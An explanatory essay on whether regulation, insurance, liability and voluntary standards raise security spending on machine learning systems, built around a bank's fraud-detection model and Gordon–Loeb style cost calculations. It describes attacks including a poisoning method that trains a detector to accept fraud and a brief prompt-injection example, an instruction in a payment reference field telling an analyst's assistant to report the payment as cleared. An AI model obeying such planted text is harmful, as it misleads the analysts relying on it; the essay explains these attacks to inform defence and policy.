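# Do standards and regulation raise security spending on machine learning systems?

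## What securing a machine learning system involves, and how a rule can change spending

A machine learning system is software that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers supply past cases, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the resulting model captures patterns in those cases, which it then applies to new ones. Attackers can break into such a system through its passwords, servers and networks, as with any other software. They can also change the model's output by influencing its training examples or its inputs. Protecting against both kinds of attack costs money, and firms have considerable freedom over how much to spend. Standards bodies, legislators and large customers write rules that might raise that spending. Whether the rules do raise it, and whether the extra spending makes anyone safer, are difficult empirical questions, partly because much of the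 spending is hard to see.

### A fraud model and the ways to attack it

A bank might use a model to screen card payments and transfers for fraud. Worldwide card-fraud losses were $33.41 billion in 2024, according to *FraudBench*, a suite of tests for fraud and credit-risk models (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026). Yet fraud is rare among transactions. In one of the *FraudBench* datasets, 0.17% of the 284,807 card payments are fraudulent. Paying people to read them all would make no economic sense, so the model scores each payment and the bank blocks or reviews the few that look most suspicious.

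An attacker can target four things: the past transactions the model learned from; the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make it up; the inputs, which here are the payments to be scored; and the ordinary software around the model, such as databases, servers and the screens on which analysts review alerts.

Data poisoning means corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A fraudster cannot directly edit the labels in a bank's records, because the bank itself marks each transaction as fraudulent or legitimate. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues showed a way around this. The attacker builds an imitation of the bank's detector, drafts fraudulent transfers that resemble the victim's usual spending, and submits only those that the imitation lets through. If the real detector also lets a transfer through, the bank records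 it as legitimate. When the model is next retrained, it learns that such transfers are normal, and the attacker can raise the amounts.

The researchers simulated this on two real bank datasets, to which they added artificial frauds. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector stole up to a million euros from thirty victims undetected. When attackers had partial or no knowledge, the detectors caught the attack between 55% and 91% of the time, but detection could take up to a couple of months, and attackers still stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average.

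Real thefts of this kind are probably harder. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The real cases they list, including a Microsoft chatbot and Gmail's spam filter, all involved models that kept learning from data that outsiders sent. A fraud model that the bank retrains on recent payments is exposed in the same way.

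In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input and leaves the model alone, for example by crafting a payment that the trained model wrongly passes. A fraudster can choose the payment's amount, time and recipient, but cannot change credit-bureau records or the bank's internal risk scores. These limits make the danger easy to misjudge. Zeng and colleagues attacked a model that predicts loan defaults. When they altered records freely and then discarded impossible ones, such as a loan whose instalments did not match its size, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the search obeyed the constraints from the start and changed only fields open to an attacker, the average was 2,832.3. A bank that used only the first test would conclude that it was safe. On a dataset of online payments, however, restricting the attack to such fields suppressed it, so a bank has to test its own system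 to know its risk.

Criminals often use much cruder methods. ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to verify people's identity, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Vassilev and colleagues report that people wore masks or held up pictures of somebody else, and some used deepfakes.

Theft of weights means copying the learned numbers that make up the model. An intruder can take the file from a server. An outsider can also approximate the model through model extraction, which means sending it many queries and building a substitute from the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that queries cannot recover a model exactly, but that a substitute can perform about as well, and that attackers often want it as a means to further attacks. A fraudster could use a private copy to rehearse evasive payments without alerting the bank. The copy need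 not be the same type of model as the original. *Foe for Fraud* (2025) reports that attacks crafted against a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, also worked against a random forest, a combination of many decision trees, that had learned from the same data.

Training data extraction means querying a model to recover the records it was trained on, or just to confirm that a particular person's record was among them. For a bank, those records are customers' payments, so customers bear much of the harm.

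Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a language model reads, so that the model follows them. A fraud model that takes in only amounts, times and categories is not vulnerable to it. But if the bank gives its analysts a language model assistant that summarises each alert, a fraudster could write an instruction in a payment's reference field telling the assistant to describe the payment as already cleared.

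### Conventional costs and costs specific to machine learning

Conventional security is the protection any computer system needs, while ML-specific security protects against attacks that exploit how a model learns or responds. Each of the bank's four assets needs some of both.

| What the bank protects | Conventional measures | ML-specific measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Access controls, backups | Provenance checks, removal of suspect records before training |
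| Model weights | Encryption, staff permissions, network monitoring | Limits on queries, monitoring for suspicious query patterns |
| Inputs | Login checks, protection of customer accounts | Adversarial testing, training on simulated attacks |
| Surrounding software | Patches, penetration tests | Tests of whether an assistant obeys planted instructions |

A provenance check establishes where a training record came from and whether anyone has altered it since. It requires record-keeping and staff time from the bank. It helps against tampering with stored or purchased data, but it would do little against the poisoning that Paladini and colleagues simulated, because every bad record came through the bank's own payment system.

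Adversarial testing means attacking one's own model before somebody else does. The main expense is skilled work, because a test can mislead if it does not reflect what a real fraudster could do, as the loan data showed. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, relays a related argument that attacks changing only a few fields are the realistic ones to try, because the fields in fraud data differ so much in scale (an amount against a yes-or-no flag). The usual remedy for weaknesses found in testing is adversarial training, in which engineers generate attacks during training and show them to the model with the correct answers. It was the strongest defence that Zeng and colleagues evaluated, while clipping extreme values, a far simpler method, proved unreliable. According to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial training requires computing to generate attacks repeatedly and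 usually sacrifices some accuracy on honest inputs.

Operators can monitor queries for patterns that suggest someone is copying the model or probing it for weaknesses. The same NIST taxonomy warns that determined, well-funded attackers can get around this monitoring, and advises caution in relying on it.

A bank's accounts are unlikely to list these items separately, and some of the cost never appears as security spending. Paladini and colleagues devised a defence similar to adversarial training. Against attackers with limited knowledge, it cut the average theft by between 31.89% and 95.55%, and in some cases stopped the fraud entirely. It also raised false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72%, depending on the model. Each false positive is an honest payment that the bank delays, which takes up an analyst's time and may lead the customer to complain. The bank pays for this in customer service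 and lost business.

Other costs are recorded as part of larger ones. The data scientists who run adversarial training would have trained the model anyway, and the extra computing is charged to the same cloud bill. Provenance records also serve data quality and audit, so no obvious share of their cost belongs to security. Organisations may not distinguish ML security from general IT security. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (Appel, 2025), a literature review, reports that people often fail to do so and can therefore put too much trust in established measures. A study that measures a rule's effect through security budgets will miss much of the ML-specific spending, and any increase it finds may have gone entirely on general measures such as firewalls.

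### Kinds of rule and kinds of check

A voluntary standard is a published set of practices that no law requires a firm to follow. Vassilev and colleagues state that their NIST guidance on attacks and defences also creates no legal requirement.

A binding rule is a requirement enforced by a penalty or by exclusion from a market. Either a law or a contract can impose one. For example, a supplier faces a binding rule if it will lose its largest customer unless it produces a certificate, even if no law requires the certificate.

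Europe has an intermediate form, the harmonised standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, and once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal, a firm that follows it is legally presumed to comply. A firm may use another method but must then show that the method meets the legal requirements. The EU's AI Act, which sets security requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, relies on such standards. One of them, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is in draft as prEN 18282.

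Who checks compliance is a separate question from whether a requirement is binding. Under self-attestation, the firm itself declares that it meets the requirement. In a third-party assessment, an independent body tests that declaration. *Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a commentary from CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, gives an example from the AI Act, which treats some AI safety components as high-risk where the product containing them needs a third-party assessment before sale. A binding rule can accept a signed declaration, and a firm can hire an auditor to check its compliance with a voluntary standard.

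### How a rule reaches the budget

For example, suppose that a successful poisoning attack would cost €300,000 (within the range of average thefts in the simulations above), that it has a 20% chance of happening in a given year, and that a defence would reduce that chance to 5%. The defence then saves an average of 0.15 × €300,000 = €45,000 a year. If it costs €30,000, including the cost of false alarms, it is worth having.

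Suppose that customers bear half of any theft. Their half is the external loss, meaning the harm from a breach that falls on people other than the breached firm. The bank's own saving falls to 0.15 × €150,000 = €22,500, so a bank that counts only its own losses will not buy the defence. In general, such a bank buys a defence when C < (p₀ − p₁) × L, where C is the yearly cost of the defence, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a successful attack without and with it, and L is the bank's own loss. Rules change or override this calculation in five ways.

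If the law requires the defence as a minimum, the bank spends the €30,000 whatever the calculation shows, as long as it was not already doing that much and expects someone to notice if it does not comply.

Liability after a breach raises L, the bank's own loss. If a court or a statute makes the bank repay its customers in full, L returns to €300,000 and the defence pays for itself. But the victims must prove that the bank was at fault, which may be hard with machine learning because a poisoned fraud model that misses thefts looks much like a mediocre one.

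Compulsory disclosure also raises L, but through other people's reactions. Customers who learn of a breach may move their accounts, and investors may value the bank less. Disclosure also affects what firms believe about p₀. A bank that reads of attacks on its rivals may decide that it had underestimated its own risk. Neither effect occurs if the bank that was attacked never detects the attack.

Inspection by a supervisor can make going without a defence more expensive for the bank even before anything has gone wrong. With a 20% chance of a visit each year and a fine of €100,000, going without costs the bank an expected €20,000 on top of the €22,500. The total of €42,500 exceeds the defence's €30,000 cost, so the bank buys it. But this result depends heavily on what the inspector checks. If €5,000 worth of documents would satisfy the inspector, the bank can buy those and avoid the fine, and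 the real defence is again worth less to it than it costs.

When one firm builds a system and another uses it, the buyer can set conditions. If the bank gets its fraud model from a vendor, it can refuse to renew the contract until the vendor shows the results of adversarial tests. The vendor then weighs the cost of testing against the value of the whole contract, which may be far larger than any likely fine. Governments can set similar conditions on what they buy.

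In the case of the €5,000 documents, spending rises but security does not improve, so the two questions need separate answers. Spending that is meant to improve security can also fail to do so. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested defences on models that predict a quantity. When the attacker prioritised stealth alone, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than having no defence. This result may not carry over to fraud detection, which is a different task, but in settings like the one tested, a rule that required only "a defence against poisoning" could make things worse.

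Either effect may fail to reach machine learning. A rule on bank computing may bring better passwords and patches while leaving the training data as exposed as before. Rules written for AI also have gaps. The AI Act's *Annex III*, the list of high-risk uses, includes systems that score people's credit but exempts those that detect financial fraud, so that entry does not bring the bank's model under the Act's security duty for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, a legal commentary, adds that the exemption applies only if fraud detection is the system's main intended use. A bank that built a similar model mainly to score loan applicants would fall under the duty.

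## The case for relying on firms, customers and voluntary standards

A bank loses money when somebody poisons its fraud model, even if the AI Act doesn't cover that model. People who would leave security to firms argue that the bank is better placed than a regulator to decide how much protection is worth buying, because it knows its own systems and pays for at least part of any breach. Its customers and insurers can press it to do more, and it can use a voluntary standard to work out how.

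### How much a firm should spend

The economic version of this view usually relies on the model in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002). Gordon and Loeb had conventional information security in mind, but the algebra does not depend on the type of attack.

The bank in the earlier example either bought a defence or did not. Gordon and Loeb let the firm spend any amount, z. If it adds nothing to its present security, an attack succeeds with probability v. L is the firm's loss from a successful attack, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks at all. (To keep things simple, treat the attack as certain, so that L is just the loss.) S(z, v) is the probability that the attack succeeds once the firm has spent z. The firm then chooses z to minimise its total cost:

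S(z, v) × L + z

Each extra euro lowers the probability by less than the euro before it, and no amount of spending brings it to zero. One family of functions with these properties is S = v/(αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is.

Suppose v = 0.5, L = €10 million, β = 1 and α = 2 per €1 million.

| Spending (€m) | Breach probability | Expected loss (€m) | Total cost (€m) |
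| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 1.08 | 16% | 1.58 | 2.66 |
| 2.00 | 10% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 5.00 | 4.5% | 0.45 | 5.45 |

The total is lowest where the last euro of spending reduces expected loss by exactly one euro, which happens when vαL/(αz + 1)² = 1. With these numbers, (2z + 1)² = 10, so z is about €1.08 million and the breach probability falls to about 16%.

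The firm should stop there, even though roughly one attack in six will still get through. Reducing the probability to 10% would cost another €0.92 million and save only €0.58 million. A rule that forced the probability below 5% would leave this firm worse off than if it had added no security. A breach therefore does not prove negligence, since a firm that spends the right amount will sometimes suffer one. The right amount depends on v, L and α, which differ between firms and which outsiders can estimate only roughly.

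Gordon and Loeb also studied a second family, S = v^(αz + 1), in which very vulnerable information is extremely expensive to protect. With L at $400,000 and α at 0.00001 per dollar, the firm should spend nothing extra if v is below about 10% or above about 70%. Their example is news that a company plans to sell a business unit, which can leak through so many people that even mild secrecy costs too much. A model that anyone can query may be similarly expensive to protect from copying, because query monitoring has limits. A uniform rule would require firms to spend more on security even in these cases.

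For both families, the best amount to spend is at most 1/e (about 37%) of the loss the firm would expect with no extra security (v × L), and is often much less. When β = 1 in the first family, the maximum is 25%, and the firm in the table should spend about 22%.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% figure for only two families of functions and left open whether it holds for others, so it isn't a general rule, though people often quote it as one. They assume a firm that cares only about average outcomes, faces a single threat and decides once. They also assume that the firm already has some security in place, so new measures carry no fixed cost. This looks doubtful for ML-specific security, because a bank that has never attacked its own model must first hire someone who can. If the fixed cost is €1 million for the firm in the table, its best total spend rises to €2.08 million, or about 42% of the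 expected loss, and is still worthwhile.

Two further limits matter more for policy. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, and their L includes only the firm's own loss, not losses to others.

The firm must also know what values to put into the model, and Gordon and Loeb concede that no simple procedure yields the probabilities. Machine learning makes them harder to estimate. A lender that relied on the naive test in Zeng and colleagues' loan-default experiment, which missed almost all the workable attacks, would set v far too low and base its supposedly optimal spending on that figure. The model can be used to calculate how much a well-informed firm should spend, but it does not establish that firms are well informed, and Gordon and Loeb opened their paper with survey evidence that many seemed to invest too little.

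### What developers and their customers want

The argument from self-interest is most convincing for model weights. A company may spend a great deal training a model, and a rival who copies the file gets the model for nothing. Seven developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, acknowledged this in July 2023 when they promised the White House that they would treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property.

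The Gordon–Loeb model partly supports this, because the optimal spending always rises with the loss, L. If the loss in the example were €1 billion instead of €10 million, the firm should spend about €15.3 million even without regulation, which would cut the breach probability to 1.6%. But the spending grows much more slowly than the loss (about fourteenfold for a hundredfold increase in the loss), and it reflects only what the developer stands to lose. If criminals use a stolen model to attack other people, the developer bears little of the harm. The incentive also varies with the kind of attack. A developer that guards its weights closely may care less about an evasion attack that hurts only a customer, and a developer that publishes its weights has no need to keep them secret.

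Customers can fill some of this gap through contracts. A bank, for example, can refuse to renew with a vendor that will not show its test results. Customers can also ask the vendor for an indemnity, a promise to cover their losses. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing discloses indemnities with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An uncapped indemnity that covered security failures would make the developer bear the customer's losses, and so raise L without any change in the law.

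There is some evidence that firms respond to motives like these. *Empirical Evidence on the Determinants of Cybersecurity Investments in Private Sector Firms* (Gordon et al., 2018) surveyed private firms about conventional cybersecurity. Firms invested more if they worried about a large loss from a breach or saw security as a competitive advantage. The second finding is consistent with customers rewarding secure suppliers.

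The survey's main question, though, was whether firms invest more when they treat cybersecurity as an important part of their internal controls over financial reporting. They did, and the effect was significant. In the United States, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess those controls every year, so one of the "private" drivers in the survey may partly be the effect of a law. The researchers also assumed from the start that private firms tend strongly to underinvest, and they discussed implications for public policy. A survey of this kind can show which attitudes go along with higher spending, but not that changing those attitudes would change the budget. This survey also did not single out machine learning.

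More recent evidence on AI buyers is less encouraging. Tevora, a cybersecurity consultancy, polled security leaders for a report on trends in 2027. Two in five said their company puts AI innovation ahead of security, and only 16% said security comes first (Hinton, 2026, *Security Leaders Say AI Innovation Comes First. Insurers Are Asking Questions*). Tevora also reports that security chiefs often get involved only after the business has approved, bought and embedded an AI tool. By then it is too late to make security a condition of the purchase. Tevora sells security advice, so it has an interest in finding that firms need more of it. But if its findings are even roughly right, many customers are not yet exerting the pressure that the argument relies on.

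### What insurers ask for, cover and exclude

An insurer that will have to pay for a breach has a reason to care about the policyholder's security, and it can charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it. Cristian Trout, a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which offers AI insurance, is among those who see a regulatory role for insurers. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, describes a newly emerging market in which some major insurers exclude AI risks, leaving room for others.

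Insurance can also lower security spending, depending on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the firm in the table buys cover for 80% of its €10 million loss, and the insurer charges every client the same premium. The firm's own loss, L, drops to €2 million. Its best spend falls from €1.08 million to about €0.21 million, and the breach probability rises from 16% to 35%. If the premium instead tracks the firm's actual breach probability, the firm pays for the whole risk through the premium and its uninsured share, so its best spend returns to €1.08 million. The best spend is also €1.08 million if the policy excludes the loss outright, because the firm then bears the full loss without a payout.

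Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research institute, spent much of 2026 reading the policy forms that insurers file with state regulators. According to Hinton's summary in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), they found that some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group has policies that do neither.

The best-known exclusions come from ISO, a part of the data company Verisk that writes standard policy forms for American insurers. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add ISO's clauses to general liability policies to exclude bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (libel, for example) arising from generative AI. More than 80% of US property and casualty policies use ISO forms of some kind, but RAND had no data on how many insurers have adopted these clauses.

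These exclusions might not apply to a fraud model. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a notice from an association of insurance agents, gives the definition of generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The assistant that summarises alerts for the bank's analysts plainly fits. A model that produces only a risk score might fit, depending on how a court interprets "response". Either way, a fraudulent transfer is not a bodily injury or a libel, so the bank's main loss would probably fall outside these clauses.

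Berkley, another insurer, has gone much further. Its "absolute" exclusion for directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary liability insurance applies to any use or development of AI, and even to the policyholder's own AI policies and procedures. An insurer with that clause has little reason to ask whether the policyholder's AI is secure, because it will not pay claims that arise from insecure AI.

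Since late 2024, AXA XL has offered firms that develop their own AI applications an addition to its policies that explicitly covers training-data poisoning. This is about as close as the market comes to insuring ML-specific security. Coalition, a cyber insurer, covers AI-caused security failures and fraudulent transfer instructions, including those that use deepfakes. Munich Re covers failures such as poor model performance and invented answers, and AIUC and Armilla sell standalone AI policies.

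Silent insurance policies probably do the least to improve security, because policyholders may think they are covered even though no insurer has charged them for the risk. RAND's researchers expect disputes over what such policies cover.

Insurers that do take an interest have so far asked fairly general questions. Jeremiah Sahlberg of Tevora told Hinton that they now ask about guidelines for using AI, inventories of AI assets, and procedures for evaluating risk. An inventory is a sensible start because a bank cannot protect a model it has forgotten about. But an insurer could not learn from the answers whether the fraud model resists evasion or whether anyone has checked its training data.

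Insurers need records of past losses to price the risk properly, and these records are poor. Businesses rank AI second among their risks in an annual survey by Allianz, yet AI is not among the top twenty causes of loss in its claims data. Hinton (2026), in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*, reports that Allianz attributes the gap to labelling, since claims that involve AI are filed under cyber, directors' liability or product liability, and most insurers have no system for tracking AI's part in them. Insurers can also learn little from public records about how often anyone poisons a fraud model, because most of these records concern other problems. Of the 713 generative AI incidents that RAND examined in one database, 84% involved misinformation or deepfakes, and 60% of the 249 generative AI lawsuits in another concerned intellectual property or improper training.

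Observers disagree about whether the market for AI insurance will improve by itself. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that cyber insurance also began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, sees insurers pulling back and proposes four government interventions to build a market. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects most lines of cover to adopt some AI exclusion quickly, though some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). In the same article, Joe Lam, who helped write the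 ISO clauses, argues that exclusions keep insurers in the market, because without them an underwriter might refuse the client.

The comparison with cyber insurance seems reasonable for ordinary losses but is weaker for very large ones. Insurers survive by spreading risk over clients who do not all suffer losses at the same time, but thousands of firms may depend on the same few models, and RAND's researchers warn that one attack could work against many systems at once. According to Sellers, Anthropic warns investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurers can put little pressure on firms to prevent losses of that size, and the Gordon–Loeb model does not apply to such losses either.

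### Standards that can change with the attacks

Attacks on machine learning change quickly, and a law that names particular defences may be out of date before anyone enforces it. A voluntary standard needs no vote in a legislature. NIST published its taxonomy of attacks and defences in January 2024 and by March 2025 had replaced it with the fuller edition by Vassilev and colleagues. Companies can also make voluntary commitments quickly. Leading AI companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026 and did not have to wait for Congress.

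Standards are not always written quickly, however. The European security standard prEN 18282 was still a draft in 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. It has to support a legal presumption of compliance, which gives everybody involved more to argue about. A guidance document like NIST's can move faster, partly because so little depends on it.

Healey (2026), in *New Innovations for Agility in Cyber Regulation and Compliance*, explains why it is hard to write a conventional cybersecurity rule that lasts. Healey, a researcher at Columbia University who has twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, describes a dilemma. A regulator can demand an outcome, but security outcomes are extremely difficult to measure. It can demand a specific action, such as patching critical flaws within 15 days, which is easy to check but may be wrong for a particular firm. Or it can retreat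 to general principles. The Pentagon once told its suppliers to correct flaws "in a timely manner", so that a company might patch a flaw in a month and then learn that the Pentagon had wanted it done in a week. (The Pentagon has since withdrawn that guidance.)

The dilemma also applies to machine learning, and may be worse there. Some defences against poisoning can backfire, and a regulator that had required one by law would need another law to remove the requirement.

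In comments to the White House science office on AI regulation, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) recommends applying existing laws on matters such as fraud and product safety, and collecting evidence before writing detailed AI mandates. Waiting has what economists call option value, which is the benefit of learning more before committing to a rule whose costs nobody can recover. If a bank must rebuild its training process around a required defence and researchers discredit that defence a year later, the bank will not get its money back even if the rule is repealed.

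This is a good argument against naming techniques too early, but a weaker one against requiring a bank to test its model and record where its data came from, because tests and records remain useful whichever defence proves best. Waiting also has a downside, which depends on how much harm attackers do in the meantime and who bears it.

### Checklists and overlapping rules

Security staff most readily object that rules make them do the wrong work. Healey calls the result "checklist compliance", meaning more paperwork than security. The blank template for a security plan under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is more than 50 pages long. In 2023, financial-sector representatives told the US National Cyber Director's office that security chiefs reported spending between 30% and more than 50% of their time on regulatory compliance. Defence companies said that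 the cost might lead firms simply to accept some risks. Sean Cairncross, the current National Cyber Director, has likewise said that cyber defence should not be a checklist that raises costs and slows the response to incidents.

These statements all concern conventional cybersecurity, and the figures come from industries that want lighter rules. The share of time spent on compliance also does not show how much of that time was wasted, since regulators require some work that a careful firm would do anyway. Whether paper compliance prevents breaches has to be measured.

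A related worry is that firms will treat the legal minimum as the target and spend less. In the simple model, this happens only if the rule also changes something else in the firm's calculation. Otherwise, a firm whose best spend is €1.08 million will keep spending that much when the law requires only €0.5 million. A rule could plausibly lower spending by reducing liability. If a firm that meets the minimum can show a court that it complied, it might escape half of its losses after a breach. Its L would then fall to €5 million, its best spend would fall to about €0.62 million, and the breach probability would rise from 16% to 22%. Customers might also accept a certificate and stop asking questions, or compliance work might take up hours that the security team would have spent on testing. The risk therefore depends on how the rule is written, particularly on what protection it gives firms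 that comply.

R Street (2025), a US think tank that favours free markets and limited government, argues that federal agencies, industry regulators and the states have together produced duplicative and even contradictory cyber requirements. A bank might have to report a single incident involving its fraud model to several authorities in different formats. Some states have tried to limit the problem in advance for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), California, New York and Illinois let these developers meet certain state duties by following federal standards, if the federal requirements are substantially equivalent. Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI framework, so the benefit is mostly prospective.

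Healey credits sector-by-sector cyber rules with substantial improvements, and he wants new ones that push firms towards better technology, much as the US Clean Air Act of 1970 drove the invention of the catalytic converter. He also now thinks that duplication matters less than it did. In *AI Can (Mostly) Solve Cyber Regulatory Harmonization and Efficiency*, Healey and Pearl (2026) describe a "harmonization tax", the burden of compliance tasks that absorb a company's effort and do little for its security. They argue that AI can remove much of it, especially where rules are duplicative or burdensome, and that most of the benefit does not require the most advanced AI agents. A company could keep one body of evidence and have software produce a separate report for each regulator. Healey mentions in his earlier article that AI roughly halved the work of drafting incident reports at Google.

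If they are right, the complaint about overlapping rules, one of the more practical reasons for preferring voluntary standards, is much weaker. It still holds where rules conflict, because software can write the same report five times but cannot satisfy two incompatible requirements. Cheaper paperwork may also worsen the checklist problem. If AI cuts the cost of the documents that satisfied the inspector in the earlier example from €5,000 to €500, the bank has even less reason to buy the real defence, unless the inspector starts testing the model instead of reading about it.

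## The case for binding rules

Gordon and Loeb's calculation includes only the firm's own loss. It also doesn't account for customers, who may be unable to tell a secure firm from an insecure one, or for other firms, whose weaknesses can spread. Each of these three omissions is a reason to expect firms to spend too little unless someone makes them spend more. The arguments come from conventional security, and applying them to machine learning takes some care.

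### Losses that fall on other people

The firm in the earlier example would lose €10 million from a breach, so it spends about €1.08 million on security and accepts a breach probability of about 16%. Suppose the same breach would also cost customers and other people €30 million. This external loss brings the total harm to €40 million. Replacing 10 with 40 in the earlier formula gives (2z + 1)² = 40, so the best level of spending for society is about €2.66 million, which lowers the breach probability to about 8%. Without a rule, the firm spends about €1.6 million less than that.

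The extra €1.58 million would reduce expected losses by €3.16 million, so it is worth spending overall. But only €0.79 million of that reduction goes to the firm. A well-informed firm that cares about its own costs will therefore refuse to spend the money, and better security advice will not change its decision.

A penalty of €30 million per breach would close the gap. The firm's own loss from a breach would rise to €40 million, so it would choose to spend €2.66 million. This approach is attractive because the regulator needs to know only how much harm the breach does to others, not how vulnerable the firm is or which defences work.

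A penalty deters less when the regulator misses some breaches. If the regulator penalises only half of them, the expected penalty is €15 million, and the firm spends €2 million and accepts a 10% breach probability. The penalty must double to €60 million to restore the right incentive. If the regulator catches one breach in ten, the penalty must be €300 million, which could easily be more than the firm is worth. A firm that goes bankrupt after losing €20 million has no reason to worry about larger losses, so it would spend only about €1.74 million however large the penalty. This is one reason to require a minimum level of security in advance instead of relying on penalties afterwards. The reason is fairly strong for machine learning, because nobody may ever notice that a fraud model was poisoned.

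This argument depends on the size of the external loss, and the €30 million figure is invented. If the loss were €2 million, the firm would underspend by only about €0.15 million, and enforcing a rule might cost more than that. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded that externalities may lead private firms to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity, but it dealt with conventional attacks. For machine learning, the external loss surely varies a lot between systems. A poisoned fraud model mostly hurts one bank and its customers, while a stolen model that helps criminals attack other people could hurt almost anyone.

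### Security that clients cannot see

Part of the external loss falls on the firm's own clients, who could in principle pay a safer firm more. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022), models what happens when clients cannot see how much a firm spends on security.

An attacker first chooses whom to hurt. Stealing cryptocurrency from an exchange's accounts hurts its clients, for example, while ransomware that stops a bank from trading mainly hurts the bank. Firms then choose their security spending and their fees, and clients choose a firm. Finally, the attacker decides how much effort to put in. If the attacker's effort is a and the firm's security is s, the attack succeeds with probability a/(a + s).

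A firm could promise strong security and charge more for it, but once it had been paid, it would do better not to provide it. Clients expect this and won't pay extra. The attacker expects it too and attacks only clients, so the firm has no losses of its own to prevent. The firm therefore spends nothing on security, and every attack succeeds.

This is too extreme to describe real banks, because the model has a single round and firms cannot build a reputation. But it does identify a problem that customer pressure alone may not solve. The paper compares three remedies: a security rating from an independent company, which is perfectly accurate in the model, a publicly known minimum level of security, and a law that makes firms repay all client losses. The table puts numbers into the paper's formulas, assuming that the attacker can keep 80% of what it steals and that a unit of security costs one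 unit of money.

| Situation | Breach probability | Security spending, as a share of the value at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clients cannot see security | 100% | 0% |
| Ratings are available and add 10% to the cost of security | 56% | 15% |
| Clients can see security | 38% | 31% |
| A known minimum set at the right level, or full liability for client losses | 38% | 31% |

Either rule gives the same result as if clients could see everything. Ahnert and colleagues call this result constrained-efficient, meaning the best a planner could achieve if it could set firms' security but not control the attacker. It still leaves a 38% chance of a breach in this example, because stopping more attacks would cost more than it saved.

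A minimum security standard assures clients that no firm can go below it, so they don't have to take a firm's word. Liability makes the firm pay for losses whoever the victim is, which removes the attacker's reason to target clients.

Ratings do surprisingly well here, leaving firms and clients together with 28% of the value at risk after thefts and security spending, compared with 31% under either rule. If ratings added 50% to the cost of security, the figure would be 21%. So the case for a rule over a rating depends heavily on how cheaply and accurately somebody can rate security. For a fraud model this looks hard, given how inaccurately the naive test in Zeng and colleagues' loan-default experiment measured the danger. But a regulator enforcing a minimum would face the same difficulty, and the Bank of Canada model assumes that firms obey it.

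Some firms may not need the rule. Card issuers in some countries voluntarily refund fraudulent payments, and according to the paper, a wealthy firm could get roughly the same result as a liability law by publicly accepting liability. The uncapped indemnities in Anthropic's prospectus might work this way for its customers, insofar as they cover security failures. A small vendor's promise to cover unlimited losses would be worth much less. Where clients can already see a firm's security, a minimum standard is either too low to matter or so high that it is wasteful, at least in a model where only the firm and its clients can be harmed.

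### Why one firm's security depends on another's

A firm may also hesitate to spend because somebody else's negligence could undo its work. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analysed this problem in *Interdependent Security*, using the example of airlines that screen their own luggage but also carry bags transferred from other airlines. They applied the same reasoning to computer networks.

Suppose that two connected firms would each lose 1,000 from a breach. A firm without protection has a 10% chance of causing its own breach, and protection costs 95 and removes that risk entirely. If the other firm is unprotected, there is also a 20% chance that a breach spreads from there, whatever the first firm does. A firm can suffer the loss only once. Its expected costs are:

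| | The other firm invests | The other firm does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This firm invests | 95 | 295 |
| This firm does not | 100 | 280 |

Investing costs a firm 5 less than not investing if the other firm also invests, but 15 more if the other firm doesn't. So there are two stable outcomes. Either both firms invest and pay 95 each, or neither invests and each expects to lose 280. Firms can get stuck in the second outcome even though both would prefer the first.

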